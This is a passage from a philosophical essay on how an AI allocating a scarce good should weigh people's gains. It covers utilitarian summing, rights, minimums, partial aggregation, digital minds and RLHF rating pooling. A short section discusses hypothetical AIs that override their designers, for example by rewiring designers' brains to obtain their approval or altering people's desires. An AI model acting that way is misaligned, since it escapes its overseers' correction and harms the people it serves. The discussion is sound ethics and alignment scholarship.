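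The cycle disappears if each outcome is compared with the best that each person could have had, instead of with one alternative at a time. Ana's complaint is then √300 minus the square root of what she gets, and Ben's is √100 minus the square root of what he gets. The strongest complaint is weakest when Ana has about 34 hours and the others have about 7.4 each. However, adding an option that nobody chooses can now change which of the other options is permissible, because it can raise the best that somebody could have had.

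## Separate persons, rights and guaranteed minimums

Suppose a woman has 100 hours of tickling to use over ten months, and in one of those months she will be three times as ticklish as usual. She should probably save all 100 hours for that month. She gets no tickling in the other nine, but nobody loses out, because she lives through all ten.

The AI in the tickling case treats ten people the way one person might treat ten months of her own life. John Rawls thought this was a basic mistake in utilitarianism. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, quote his complaint that utilitarians extend to society "the principle of choice for one man", and that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. When we go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, the person who suffers also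 benefits. But society isn't an extra person who feels both Ben's loss and Ana's gain. If we use Ben for Ana's sake, he gets no "overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

Rawls's words suggest that utilitarians extend one person's prudence to society, as if society were a bigger person. Many arguments for utilitarianism don't do this, as Chappell and Meissner point out. Harsanyi's impartial observer comes close, since she weighs ten people's lives as ten lives she might have, but his aggregation theorem doesn't, because each person keeps a separate ranking throughout. The objection therefore threatens utilitarianism itself only if it is about what the sum recommends, however people argue for utilitarianism.

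To isolate the problem, suppose the AI has a new supply of 100 hours to give out every month for ten months. In one version, the ten people take turns at being the most ticklish, so each has a conversion rate of 3 for one month and 1 for the other nine. If the AI always gives everything to the most ticklish person, everyone ends up with 300 units, compared with 120 from equal shares. That would be hard to object to. In the other version, Ana is the most ticklish every month, so she ends up with 3,000 units and the others get nothing. Equal shares would have given each of the others 100. The total is 3,000 in both versions, so they are equally good if only the sum counts.

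Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who benefit are separate persons too, each with only one life. Ana could say this of herself, since she loses 270 units under an equal split of the original 100 hours and gets nothing in return. They also quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts that a benefit to one person can justify a loss to another. The philosopher David Brink adds that Rawls's own theory often requires the wealthy to make uncompensated sacrifices.

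So a lack of compensation alone can't make a policy wrong. But these taxes help people who have less than the taxpayer, so they don't show why Ben should go without for the sake of someone who is no worse off than he is.

### Valuing each person separately

Singer describes another worry, that utilitarians seem to treat people as containers for happiness, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents go into another. Chappell illustrates this with Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. She sees that the total will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

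Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep mistake, but he denies that utilitarianism requires it. A utilitarian can regard each person's happiness as a distinct good, and want Ana's for Ana's sake and Ben's for Ben's. Connie should then feel torn, because she has equally strong reasons to help each victim and can't help both. Two goods can be weighed against each other without being interchangeable. For example, an art lover might use one painting to smother a fire that would destroy five others, and still regret losing that particular painting.

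This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must be indifferent to individuals, but it doesn't get Ben any tickling. An AI that valued all ten people separately would regret the nine losses and still give Ana every hour. In the ten-month example, it would have losses to regret only in the version where Ana was always the most ticklish, because only then would anyone do worse than under equal shares. But it would still rank the two versions equally. The remaining objection is that the sum gives no weight to whether the people who lose are also the people who gain.

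Changing the welfare function solves part of this problem. If the AI takes the square root of each person's total happiness over the ten months and adds these up, taking turns scores about 173 and Ana's monopoly about 55. This would not have satisfied Nozick, who thought there were things nobody may do to a person, however well the outcome scores.

### What a ban on taking leaves open

Nozick called these limits side constraints. They restrict what an agent may do, rather than giving it the goal of reducing bad treatment overall. Suppose each of the ten people holds a ticket for ten hours, and the AI can stop a thief from stealing two tickets only by confiscating Ben's. An AI with the goal of minimising theft would confiscate it, but an AI under a side constraint would not, even though the thief would then steal two.

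In the original case, nobody owns the hours, so a ban on taking doesn't apply to handing them out. The AI doesn't use Ben either, since Ana would enjoy the tickling just as much if he had never existed. An AI that maximises total happiness within the ban therefore gives Ana all 100 hours. Once they belong to her, the ban forbids taking even one back for Ben.

The same gap could matter on a larger scale. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of this kind treat giving away your own possessions as optional and giving away other people's as wrong. Under such theories, humans could keep what they own, even if digital minds would get more well-being out of it. But those minds might have the stronger claim to state aid and to natural resources that nobody owns yet.

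Property rights do more for Ben if people can trade. Say that everyone has a ticket for ten hours, a bar of chocolate is worth 1 unit of happiness to anybody, and Ana has plenty of chocolate. An hour is worth three bars to her and one to Ben, so they both gain if she buys one of his hours for two bars. If she buys all 90 of the other people's hours at that price, she has all 100, and Ben has 20 bars, worth 20 units to him, instead of ten hours worth 10. Maximising total happiness would also give Ana all the hours, but with trade everyone is better off than under equal shares.

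That suggests much of Ben's complaint is about not being paid. An AI that only maximises the total has no reason to pay him, because moving chocolate from Ana to Ben leaves the total the same. And he can sell his hours only if someone has given him a ticket, but a ban on taking doesn't require anyone to give him one.

### A guaranteed minimum

A more direct solution is to guarantee everyone a minimum before the AI maximises the total. A minimum of eight hours each uses 80 hours, and the AI gives the remaining 20 to Ana, who ends up with 28. Total happiness is 156 units, since Ana gets 84 and the other nine get 8 each. Raising the minimum by an hour lowers total happiness by another 18 units, because Ana loses nine hours worth 27 units to her and the others gain only 9 units from them.

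In this case the guarantee gives much the same result as the welfare function that adds square roots, which gave Ana 25 hours. The results differ more when conversion rates are more extreme. If Ana got 1,000 units from an hour, the square-root rule would leave the others with about six minutes each, but the guarantee would still give them eight hours each. The guarantee also limits Gus, who can barely feel tickling, to eight hours, whereas maximin gave him most of the hours.

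Another advantage of a minimum in hours is that the AI can provide it without comparing people's feelings. But eight hours give Gus only 0.08 units of happiness, so the guarantee does little for him. If the AI instead guaranteed everyone 8 units of happiness, Gus would need 800 hours, and the guarantee would be impossible to meet.

The AI also needs a rule for when there isn't enough to give everybody the minimum. Eighty hours is enough for all ten people to get eight each, but 79 is enough for only nine of them. If the AI gives those nine their minimum and then uses the remaining seven hours to maximise total happiness, they go to Ana and the tenth person gets nothing, so a one-hour shortfall leaves that person eight hours worse off. Giving everyone 7.9 hours seems better in this example, though an equal split would be a poor way to share out a medicine that works only at the full dose.

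Guarantees become harder to keep if the number of claimants can grow. When the AI added 99 copies of Ana, there were 109 individuals to tickle, and eight hours each would have taken 872 hours. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic income, which people often propose as a response to unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds multiply quickly and have as strong a claim to the income as humans do, the money could soon run out. Equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to live on. Payments based on how much each recipient benefits would go to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

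Avoiding this seems to require favouring humans over digital minds that need the money more, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. Limits on reproduction could apply to humans too. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would probably restrict this, perhaps by requiring would-be parents to set aside enough money in advance to meet each child's needs. If such a rule would be fair to humans then, a similar rule could be fair to digital minds.

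### Giving humanity a small share

Shulman and Bostrom also consider reserving a fixed share of resources for humans. They compare three policies for dividing the future's resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, such as digital minds that are far cheaper to make happy:

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | nothing |
| B | nothing | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

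A total utilitarian likes B best but would rate C about 99.99% as good. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make possible many orders of magnitude more wealth than exists today, so from an ordinary human point of view C may be more than 90% as desirable as A. They therefore think it would be attractive, while the outcome is still unknown, to make C more likely at the expense of both A and B.

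The 90% figure depends on how quickly human returns diminish. If happiness rises with the square root of resources, humans with 0.01% of everything are only 1% as happy as they would be with all of it. C does much better if human happiness approaches a ceiling, as it did on one curve in the tickling case. On that curve, C reaches 90% of A once total resources are about 90,000 times what it would take to bring humans halfway to the ceiling, which may be realistic if the resources include other galaxies. In the tickling case, 0.01% of the time is 36 seconds, or four seconds for each of the nine.

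Shulman and Bostrom offer C as a compromise. It hedges against being wrong about ethics and makes conflict less likely, but they don't claim to have worked out what each side is owed. They think the arrangement would be harder to maintain than to describe, because humans would be outnumbered and much slower. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement.

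Designing minds to agree with us may be wrong in itself, as many people would think it wrong for parents to engineer their children's values. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have no natural default, so they have to give a new mind some preferences. They add that programmers might be able to build these minds without the guilt or inner conflict that an engineered child might suffer. These replies make the proposal easier to accept, though the people choosing the preferences would still be the ones who benefit from them.

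### Claims that are too small to count

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's gains and losses at all. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, wrote that "suffering is not additive in this way", because however many people have minor headaches, their pain doesn't add up to anyone having a migraine. If we can save either one person or several others from the same harm, he would toss a coin to give everybody an equal chance.

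His point is awkward for someone trying to help Ben. An equal split produces 120 units across ten people, so no one person feels them all, whereas Ana would feel all 300 of hers.

Most critics of adding don't go as far as Taurek. Scanlon thought we should free the man trapped in the television station, however many football fans would miss part of the match. But he allowed that numbers can matter when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

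Parfit explained the television case differently. He thought we should help the trapped man because the man is so much worse off than the viewers. We can test this with cases where the smaller benefits go to people who are badly off. Chappell and Meissner describe a choice between giving a million children with cancer five more years of life each and giving one adult fifty more years. Surely we should help the children, but someone who refuses to add up smaller benefits might have to choose the adult.

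As with any finite priority for the worse off, though, enough viewers would outweigh the trapped man. Chappell and Meissner suggest that we resist this conclusion only because we can't grasp such large numbers, and react much the same to a million viewers as to a billion.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version of Scanlon's view. He summarises it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), which is about public spending on health:

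1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its owner would gain, and the worse off they would be without that gain.
4. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of claims that count, weighted by their strength.

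On this view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can be more important than saving one life, but preventing headaches never can be. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, in which 64% gave this pair of answers. 31% would save the life in both cases, and only about 5% thought preventing enough headaches could matter more than saving the life. He warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, since people interested in the question were more likely to answer.

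Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking what people may do with their own resources. A man facing paraplegia may spend his money on preventing it, even if the same money could save a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache. We can sympathise with the first preference but not the second, so only the claim to avoid paraplegia can be weighed against a life.

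In the tickling case, limits on adding up people's claims protect the wrong person, Ana. Suppose the choice is between equal shares and giving Ana everything. She would get 30 units from an equal share and 300 from having everything, so she has 270 at stake, while each of the nine others has 10. If claims of 10 are too weak to count against a claim of 270, only Ana's claim remains and she gets everything. If they do count, they total 90, and she still gets everything.

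The result is the same if the AI considers each person's ten hours separately. Ben's ten hours are worth 10 units to him and 30 to Ana, so although his claim now looks strong enough to count, hers is stronger. The same is true for each of the other eight people.

Refusing to add up small claims can give Ana everything even when maximising the total would not. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 hours to share, and Ana is slightly less ticklish than the rest, so she gets 0.9 units from an hour and they get 1. Equal shares produce almost 100 units in total, more than the 90 produced by giving Ana all the hours. But Ana has nearly 90 units at stake, and each of the others has only 0.1. If a claim of 0.1 is too small to count against hers, she gets all 100 hours. Chappell and Meissner make a similar objection with the example of taking a dollar from each of a billion poor people to give a rich person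 a billion dollars.

Voorhoeve's principle can avoid this because a claim's strength also depends on how badly off its owner would be. Equal shares would leave Ana at 30, but giving her everything would leave Ben at zero. If we measure claims by differences between square roots, hers is about 11.8 and each of the others' is about 3.2. She still has the strongest claim, but the other nine claims now total about 28.5, so equal shares win if those claims count.

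The nine people's claims might be too weak to count. If a claim had to be at least a third as strong as the strongest one, all nine would drop out and Ana would get everything again. Here, priority for the worse off protects the nine, and the limit on adding claims together can only remove that protection. With logarithms, having nothing is infinitely bad, so each of the nine has a stronger claim than Ana and the limit neither harms nor helps them.

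### Horton's objection

Partial aggregation, the view that we should add up some claims and ignore others, also has trouble when we combine groups. Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that this problem is fatal to the view. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the argument using hospital wards. Ward A has one dying man, ward B has five people who will each lose a limb, ward C has 100 people facing paraplegia, and ward D has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. In this example, four lost limbs matter exactly as much as one death, four lost fingers matter exactly as much as one case of paraplegia, and lost fingers don't count at all against a death.

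| If we can treat only | We should treat | Because |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | five limbs outweigh one life |
| C or D | D | 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia |
| A or D | A | fingers don't count against a life |
| B or C | C | 100 cases of paraplegia outweigh five limbs |

Suppose we merge A with C, and B with D. B and D both win in the first two rows, which suggests treating them, but A and C both win in the last two, which suggests the opposite. Whichever merged ward we choose, we reject a pair of winners. Hart shows that every view of this kind faces this problem.

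Choosing B and D has a worse consequence. We start by preferring to save the dying man in A over the fingers in D. We then add 100 people facing paraplegia to his group, and only five people facing the loss of a limb to the other. His group has gained more patients with worse injuries, yet we now choose to treat the other group. Hart thinks no acceptable view can imply this, so we should treat A and C.

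He argues that we can tolerate two winners losing when they are combined. A football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team that plays well together. But patients don't work as a team, and a finger matters as much to its owner whoever else needs treatment. Defenders of partial aggregation have to say that claims can affect each other in some other way. They might say that the dying man's claim takes away the moral force of the claims to save a finger, even though those claims were strong enough to outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia when he wasn't involved.

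Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds a related problem in deciding which claim to measure the others against. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and we should save the ten. We then add ten people facing mild impairment to each side. Suppose also that mild impairment counts against severe impairment but not against death. If we compare each claim with the strongest one on the opposite side, the ten added to the dying person's side count and the ten added to the other side don't, although all twenty have equally strong claims. If we compare every claim with the strongest one on either side, none of the twenty counts, even though the ten on the dying person's side are competing only with people whose claims are close to theirs.

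Horton has also argued that partial aggregation gives unacceptable results when we make several decisions under risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same difficulty arises without risk and comes from questionable principles about how to choose over time.

Chappell and Meissner discuss an example of Parfit's that shows why repeated choices matter. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, we make this choice once for each person. If we always choose the year, everyone gains a year. If we always choose the minutes, everyone gains about a million minutes, which is about two years.

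Chappell and Meissner conclude that we should choose the minutes even if we choose only once, because each round of minutes is worth the same whatever we do in the other rounds. But when we make the choice a million times, each person who gives up a year gets two years back. When we make it once, one person gives up a year so that everyone else can have a minute, and he gets nothing in return.

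## What the objection shows about AI systems, imagined and real

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask us to imagine an unstoppable "Golem Genie" that will take whatever moral principles we give it and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. They expect that, given hedonistic utilitarianism, it would turn all available resources into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. They think an extremely capable AI told to maximise pleasure might do the same.

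Whether this AI is wrong in how it measures pleasure or in maximising the total depends on what its designers mean by pleasure. If they mean any reward signal, including a number inside a computer, the AI could build trillions of tiny systems that push this number as high as it will go. If those systems feel nothing, the measure is wrong. If they do feel pleasure, a hedonist can't fault the measure and has to either accept the result or reject maximising the total.

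This universe is very different from one in which Ana has all the tickling, because every mind in it is equally happy. Once the AI had finished, there would be no inequality for a welfare function that favours the worse off to correct. Any objection would have to be about the people the AI replaced, or about how many minds it may create.

Muehlhauser and Helm also consider a definition of pleasure based on the human brain, where certain regions seem to add pleasure to sensations that are not otherwise pleasant. An AI could rebuild our brains so that lying still on the ground felt as good as anything can. Whether this definition would be the wrong measure depends on the theory of well-being, as it did with drugs and electrodes.

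Having the AI satisfy desires instead of producing pleasure doesn't help, because it could make everyone want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that this would also remove conflicts between people. In the tickling case, the AI could stop the other nine from wanting any tickling and then give Ana all 100 hours. This would frustrate nobody, and Ben would no longer complain, but only because the AI had changed what he wanted.

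They conclude from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. That is reasonable for a universe of tiny minds, but it doesn't explain the objection to the tickling case. Ben objects that he gets no pleasure, and he could make that complaint even if pleasure were the only thing that mattered.

A strip from the webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* is much closer to the tickling case. An AI that maximises total happiness finds that a man called Felix can become happier and happier, so it makes everyone else build pyramids for him. The AI has measured happiness correctly, so the problem is its goal of maximising the total. But unlike Ben, the people building the pyramids lose something they already had, and a rule against forced labour would protect them.

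Felix's happiness also compounds, which affects whether the AI would copy him. If his happiness were the square of the hours he received, one Felix with 100 hours would have 10,000 units of happiness, while two with 50 hours each would have 5,000 in total. The AI would therefore keep a single Felix. If each extra hour added less happiness than the one before, the AI would have a reason to make copies.

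### Whether a clever machine would refuse

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that stories like these are incoherent. The nanny is an AI that tries to make humanity happy by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. It must be intelligent enough that nobody can stop it, yet believe that benevolence could mean forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this plan.

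He supports this by arguing that a very intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it sometimes has to stop reasoning before it has considered everything. If its designers told it that the drip was not what they intended, it would have evidence that something had gone wrong. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects the machine to notice that this contradicts what it knows about itself, and to redesign itself to take more account of context.

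Muehlhauser and Helm had already rejected the idea that intelligence makes a machine open to moral argument. They prefer to speak of a machine's power to achieve its goals, because people associate "intelligence" with other good qualities. A burglar can understand why the householder objects, and may use that knowledge to choose a time when nobody is home. A machine could likewise predict every objection to its plan and still have no goal that gives it a reason to stop.

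Loosemore replies that he assumes only that the machine is consistent, not that it shares our values. But a machine can consistently assign some probability to being wrong and still carry out its plan. Suppose the AI assigns an 80% chance to Ana getting 3 units from each hour and a 20% chance to her getting only half a unit. Her expected rate is 2.5 units an hour, which is still the highest, so the AI still gives her everything.

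The effect of the designers' protest depends on what the machine treats as uncertain. If its goal is to do what they meant, the protest is excellent evidence that it has misunderstood them. A machine whose goal is to maximise happiness would instead treat the protest as evidence about happiness, and may conclude only that a few designers are upset.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, doubts that an instruction to check with the designers would solve this. An AI told to maximise their satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore answers that if the AI must ask before acting, rewiring them without asking would break that requirement. He is right if asking is a limit on what the AI may do, like one of Nozick's side constraints, but if the designers' approval is another quantity to maximise, the AI might still rewire them to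 get it.

Loosemore also thinks these stories assume an AI built from explicit logical statements, with its goal written down in one place. He contrasts this with systems in which many small elements adjust to one another, as they do in a brain. In 2014 he noted that the only general-purpose intelligences in existence were of the second kind, namely about seven billion people. Today's language models are neural networks, so they are closer to the second kind. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean by making someone happy, which probably makes the cruder misunderstandings less likely.

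His argument helps Ben much less, because the AI in the tickling case hasn't misunderstood anything. If the designer confirms that she wants the largest sum, the AI has no contradiction left to notice. We also can't assume that anyone sufficiently intelligent would find the result absurd, since Edgeworth worked out a similar result and approved of it.

The habit of checking would still help someone who asked for the most happiness without working out what that implied. If the AI told her that Ana would get all 100 hours, she could withdraw the instruction before the AI acted on it. She would then have to decide what she wanted instead.

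### How training combines people's ratings

A chatbot's training can combine different people's preferences even if nobody gives the chatbot a total to maximise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers usually pool these choices and train the model to produce the kind of response that raters prefer.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model to work out what this pooling does. They assume that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that a person's liking for an option is a weighted sum of its features. Under these assumptions, training on pooled ratings has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and copying that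 person's choice.

Suppose the ten people in the tickling case are the raters, and they choose between giving Ana all 100 hours and giving everyone ten. Each person chooses whichever option is best for themselves. Ana prefers the first by 270 units of happiness, and the other nine prefer the second by 10 units each. A system trained on their pooled choices picks the equal split 90% of the time, although giving Ana all the hours produces more total happiness.

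The table compares this with other ways of combining the ten people's preferences. It measures welfare relative to a random choice between the two options, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do.

| Method | Chance that Ana gets everything | Ana | Each other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 100% | +135 | −5 | +90 |
| Train on pooled choices | 10% | −108 | +4 | −72 |
| Follow the majority | 0% | −135 | +5 | −90 |
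| Maximise the sum, but let nobody fall below −1 | 60% | +27 | −1 | +18 |
| Maximise the sum, but let nobody fall below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling protects the nine because it mostly leaves out how much people care. It also removes Ben's reason to exaggerate, because he can only say which option he prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if raters always choose the option they like better, nobody in their model can gain by lying.

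Ignoring how much people care can also be disastrous. Suppose a system copies the choice of a random person, and the options are a joke that nine people would enjoy by 1 unit each and a painkiller that would relieve Eve's agony by 500. If everyone always chooses what they like better, the system tells the joke 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that copying a random person can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. In the worst cases, as in this one, most people have a weak preference and a few have a very strong preference for the opposite.

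Real people aren't perfectly consistent, so the strength of their preferences has some effect. In the usual model of such choices, someone who prefers one option by an amount d picks it with probability e^d ÷ (1 + e^d). If one unit of happiness counts as d = 1, each of the nine chooses the joke about 73% of the time and Eve always chooses the painkiller. The system then tells the joke about 66% of the time. But Eve can't choose the painkiller more than 100% of the time, so her agony has hardly more effect than a preference of 10 units would.

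### What happens if developers add up the ratings

An alternative is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and then add them up. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is easier than it sounds. They summarise a system by its "impact", a list of numbers that measure how much more of each feature its choices deliver than random choices would. If the system distributes food, for example, one number could measure how much it favours poorer places.

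Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers, and so is the total. The achievable impacts form a shape with flat sides, so the largest total is always at a corner, where the system never mixes options. The best division is also an extreme one in the tickling case with constant returns. But when the system faces many different questions, the best options can favour different people.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to justify adding up preferences, but the theorem doesn't show how to put different people's preferences on one scale. Their statistical model estimates how strong a preference is from how consistently someone chooses. If Ana chooses tickling over chocolate 95% of the time and Ben does 73% of the time, her preference comes out about three times as strong as his. But Ben may hesitate because he loves both, so adding these numbers gives decisive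 people more influence than hesitant ones, unless the designers correct for it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried their methods on people's choices from four existing datasets:

| Subject | Who chose | What they chose between |
|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue, 45 choices each | Recipients described by seven features, such as distance and poverty |
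| Kidneys | Respondents who each made about 400 choices | Patients described by five features, such as years of life gained |
| Trolley problems | Participants in the Moral Machine experiment with 100 to 500 choices each | Groups drawn from 20 types of character |
| Chatbot responses | 2,387 raters with at least 20 choices each | Responses reduced to 15 features |

In calculations for the chatbot responses, maximising the sum, training on pooled choices and copying a random person each left some raters worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare removed these losses, but the higher the minimum, the more average welfare fell. Most of this fall came from protecting a few people whose preferences were hard to satisfy without making others much worse off.

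A minimum gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the tickling example, a minimum of −1 effectively multiplies the other nine people's preferences by three. Their combined preference for the equal split rises from 90 units to 270, which equals Ana's preference for having everything, so the system can mix the two options. In the datasets, the minimum applies to each person's welfare across all the questions, so gains on one question can offset losses on another.

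In all four datasets, copying a random person lost only a limited part of the largest possible total. People who judged the kidney and food cases differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. Those who judged the trolley problems and the chatbot responses often disagreed about which option was better, but their disagreements didn't have the structure that makes the worst cases so bad. This is reassuring about these datasets, but it doesn't rule out a case like Eve's elsewhere.

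These figures come from calculations based on estimated preferences, not from trained chatbots. They also measure how well a system satisfies the people who made the choices, and those are not always the people it affects. In the kidney data, "welfare" means how much the respondents like the system's decisions, so a system could score well even if a patient dies. A developer who wanted to maximise patients' welfare would need different data.

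### Whose goals count

Someone has to decide who rates the responses, how much weight each rater gets and where to set any minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers who use pooled ratings already make some of these choices when they decide whom to recruit. If Ana supplied 60% of the ratings in the tickling example, the system would give her everything 60% of the time.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish between direct alignment, where an AI does what its operator wants, and social alignment, which also takes account of everyone else it affects. If Ana owns the AI and tells it to give her all the hours, it can be perfectly directly aligned without adding up anyone's happiness. Better engineering may help an AI carry out its operator's wishes, but it won't settle a conflict between Ana and the other nine. Korinek and Balwit think settling such conflicts requires governance, including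 enforcing existing norms on the people who build and run AI systems and designing new norms for the systems themselves.

The tickling case therefore seems less like a prediction about AI in general. A commercial AI might be more likely to favour Ana because she pays for the service than because she is ticklish. The case is most relevant to a public body or charity that sincerely wants to benefit everyone and needs a rule for doing so.

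Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such an operator shouldn't try to maximise people's combined preferences. They think an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. An AI entertainer might have to give everyone a turn, while an AI in a hospital might have to treat the most urgent cases first. Neither standard would depend on whether Ana's pleasure is three times as strong as Ben's.

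These standards would deal with the tickling case more directly than a new welfare function, because they apply to the treat itself and not to everyone's whole life. But the ten people still have to agree on them. Ana may hold out for extra hours, and the result may depend on what happens if negotiations fail, as it does in Nash bargaining. Roles also cover familiar situations better than new ones. For example, there is no established standard for dividing the world's energy between people and digital minds.

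### What people and models choose

Moore and colleagues compared the sum with Nash welfare using health proposals whose benefits were lower costs, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. In their main set of scenarios, each of three equal groups gained 1, 51 or 101 units.

When the two rules led to different proposals and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses (54%) favoured the proposal with the larger product, 37 (17%) favoured the one with the larger sum, and 63 favoured the remaining proposal. Other participants saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both. Among those who saw both charts, 158 responses favoured the proposal with the larger product and 24 favoured the one with the larger sum.

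The charts mattered because the task was hard without them. When the same proposal was best under both rules, participants who saw just the numbers chose it in only 56 of 132 responses (42%), compared with the third expected from guessing. Those who saw charts chose it in 85 to 100 responses. Participants who saw only the chart that represented the sum still clearly preferred the product, so the charts probably didn't create that preference.

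The limited choice of numbers also gives reason to doubt that the product itself attracted people. With only 1, 51 and 101 available, the two rules strictly disagree only in cases like the earlier example, where the proposal with the larger product gives every group 51. Someone who simply disliked inequality, or wanted the best result for the worst-off group, would choose that proposal too.

Moore and colleagues partly answer this with further comparisons. Participants also preferred the product to the sum in scenarios with randomly chosen numbers, and they preferred the product to maximin when those two rules disagreed. In earlier experiments they review, people preferred maximising the total to maximin. These results suggest that many people want a compromise between the total and the position of the worst off. Moore and colleagues' participants were all adults in the United States, so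 people elsewhere might choose differently.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written instructions for calculating the sum, the product or both. The most capable model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When the two rules gave different answers, it favoured the product even more strongly than people did.

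But if GPT-4 had been calculating products, it should also have chosen correctly when both rules led to the same proposal. In the main set of scenarios, it did so more often than chance only when the instructions explained how to calculate the product. With randomly chosen numbers, it did so under every set of instructions. Its answers resembled the human ones in some cases, but they don't show that it followed a stable rule. Smaller models' choices were closer to chance.

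### What a test of an allocator would need

Choosing between finished proposals is different from handing out resources one at a time. Suppose someone asks a model 100 times who should get the next hour of tickling, without mentioning the earlier hours. It might reasonably answer "Ana" every time, because she would enjoy it most. Each answer looks harmless, but together they give Ana all 100 hours. To test for this, researchers would have to let the model make the whole series of decisions and then check how much each person received.

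A test of an AI system would also have to vary how much people benefit from the same resources. In Moore and colleagues' scenarios, participants saw what each group would gain but had no reason to think that one group turned resources into benefits more efficiently than another. If a model gives Ana about 25 hours when her conversion rate is 3, its choice fits both the square-root rule and a guarantee of eight hours each. The two rules give very different results when her rate is 1,000, so asking the model again at that rate would help show which one its decisions resemble.

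The wording of the instruction matters too. Asking for the "best compromise" rather than the greatest total benefit invites a model to look for a proposal everyone could accept. A model might recommend equal shares when asked for its opinion and still give Ana everything when an operator tells it to maximise the total.

An operator could also ask a model to write a program that allocates resources, instead of having the model make the decisions itself. The program might use the sum simply because programmers often do. Moore and colleagues found this habit in existing research. One project, Value Kaleidoscope, lists the values for and against an action, such as lying to protect a friend, and adds up their weights to reach a verdict. Multiplying would have given a different answer from adding in 1,521 of the 98,694 cases they examined. This is about 1.5%, although their table gives 15%.
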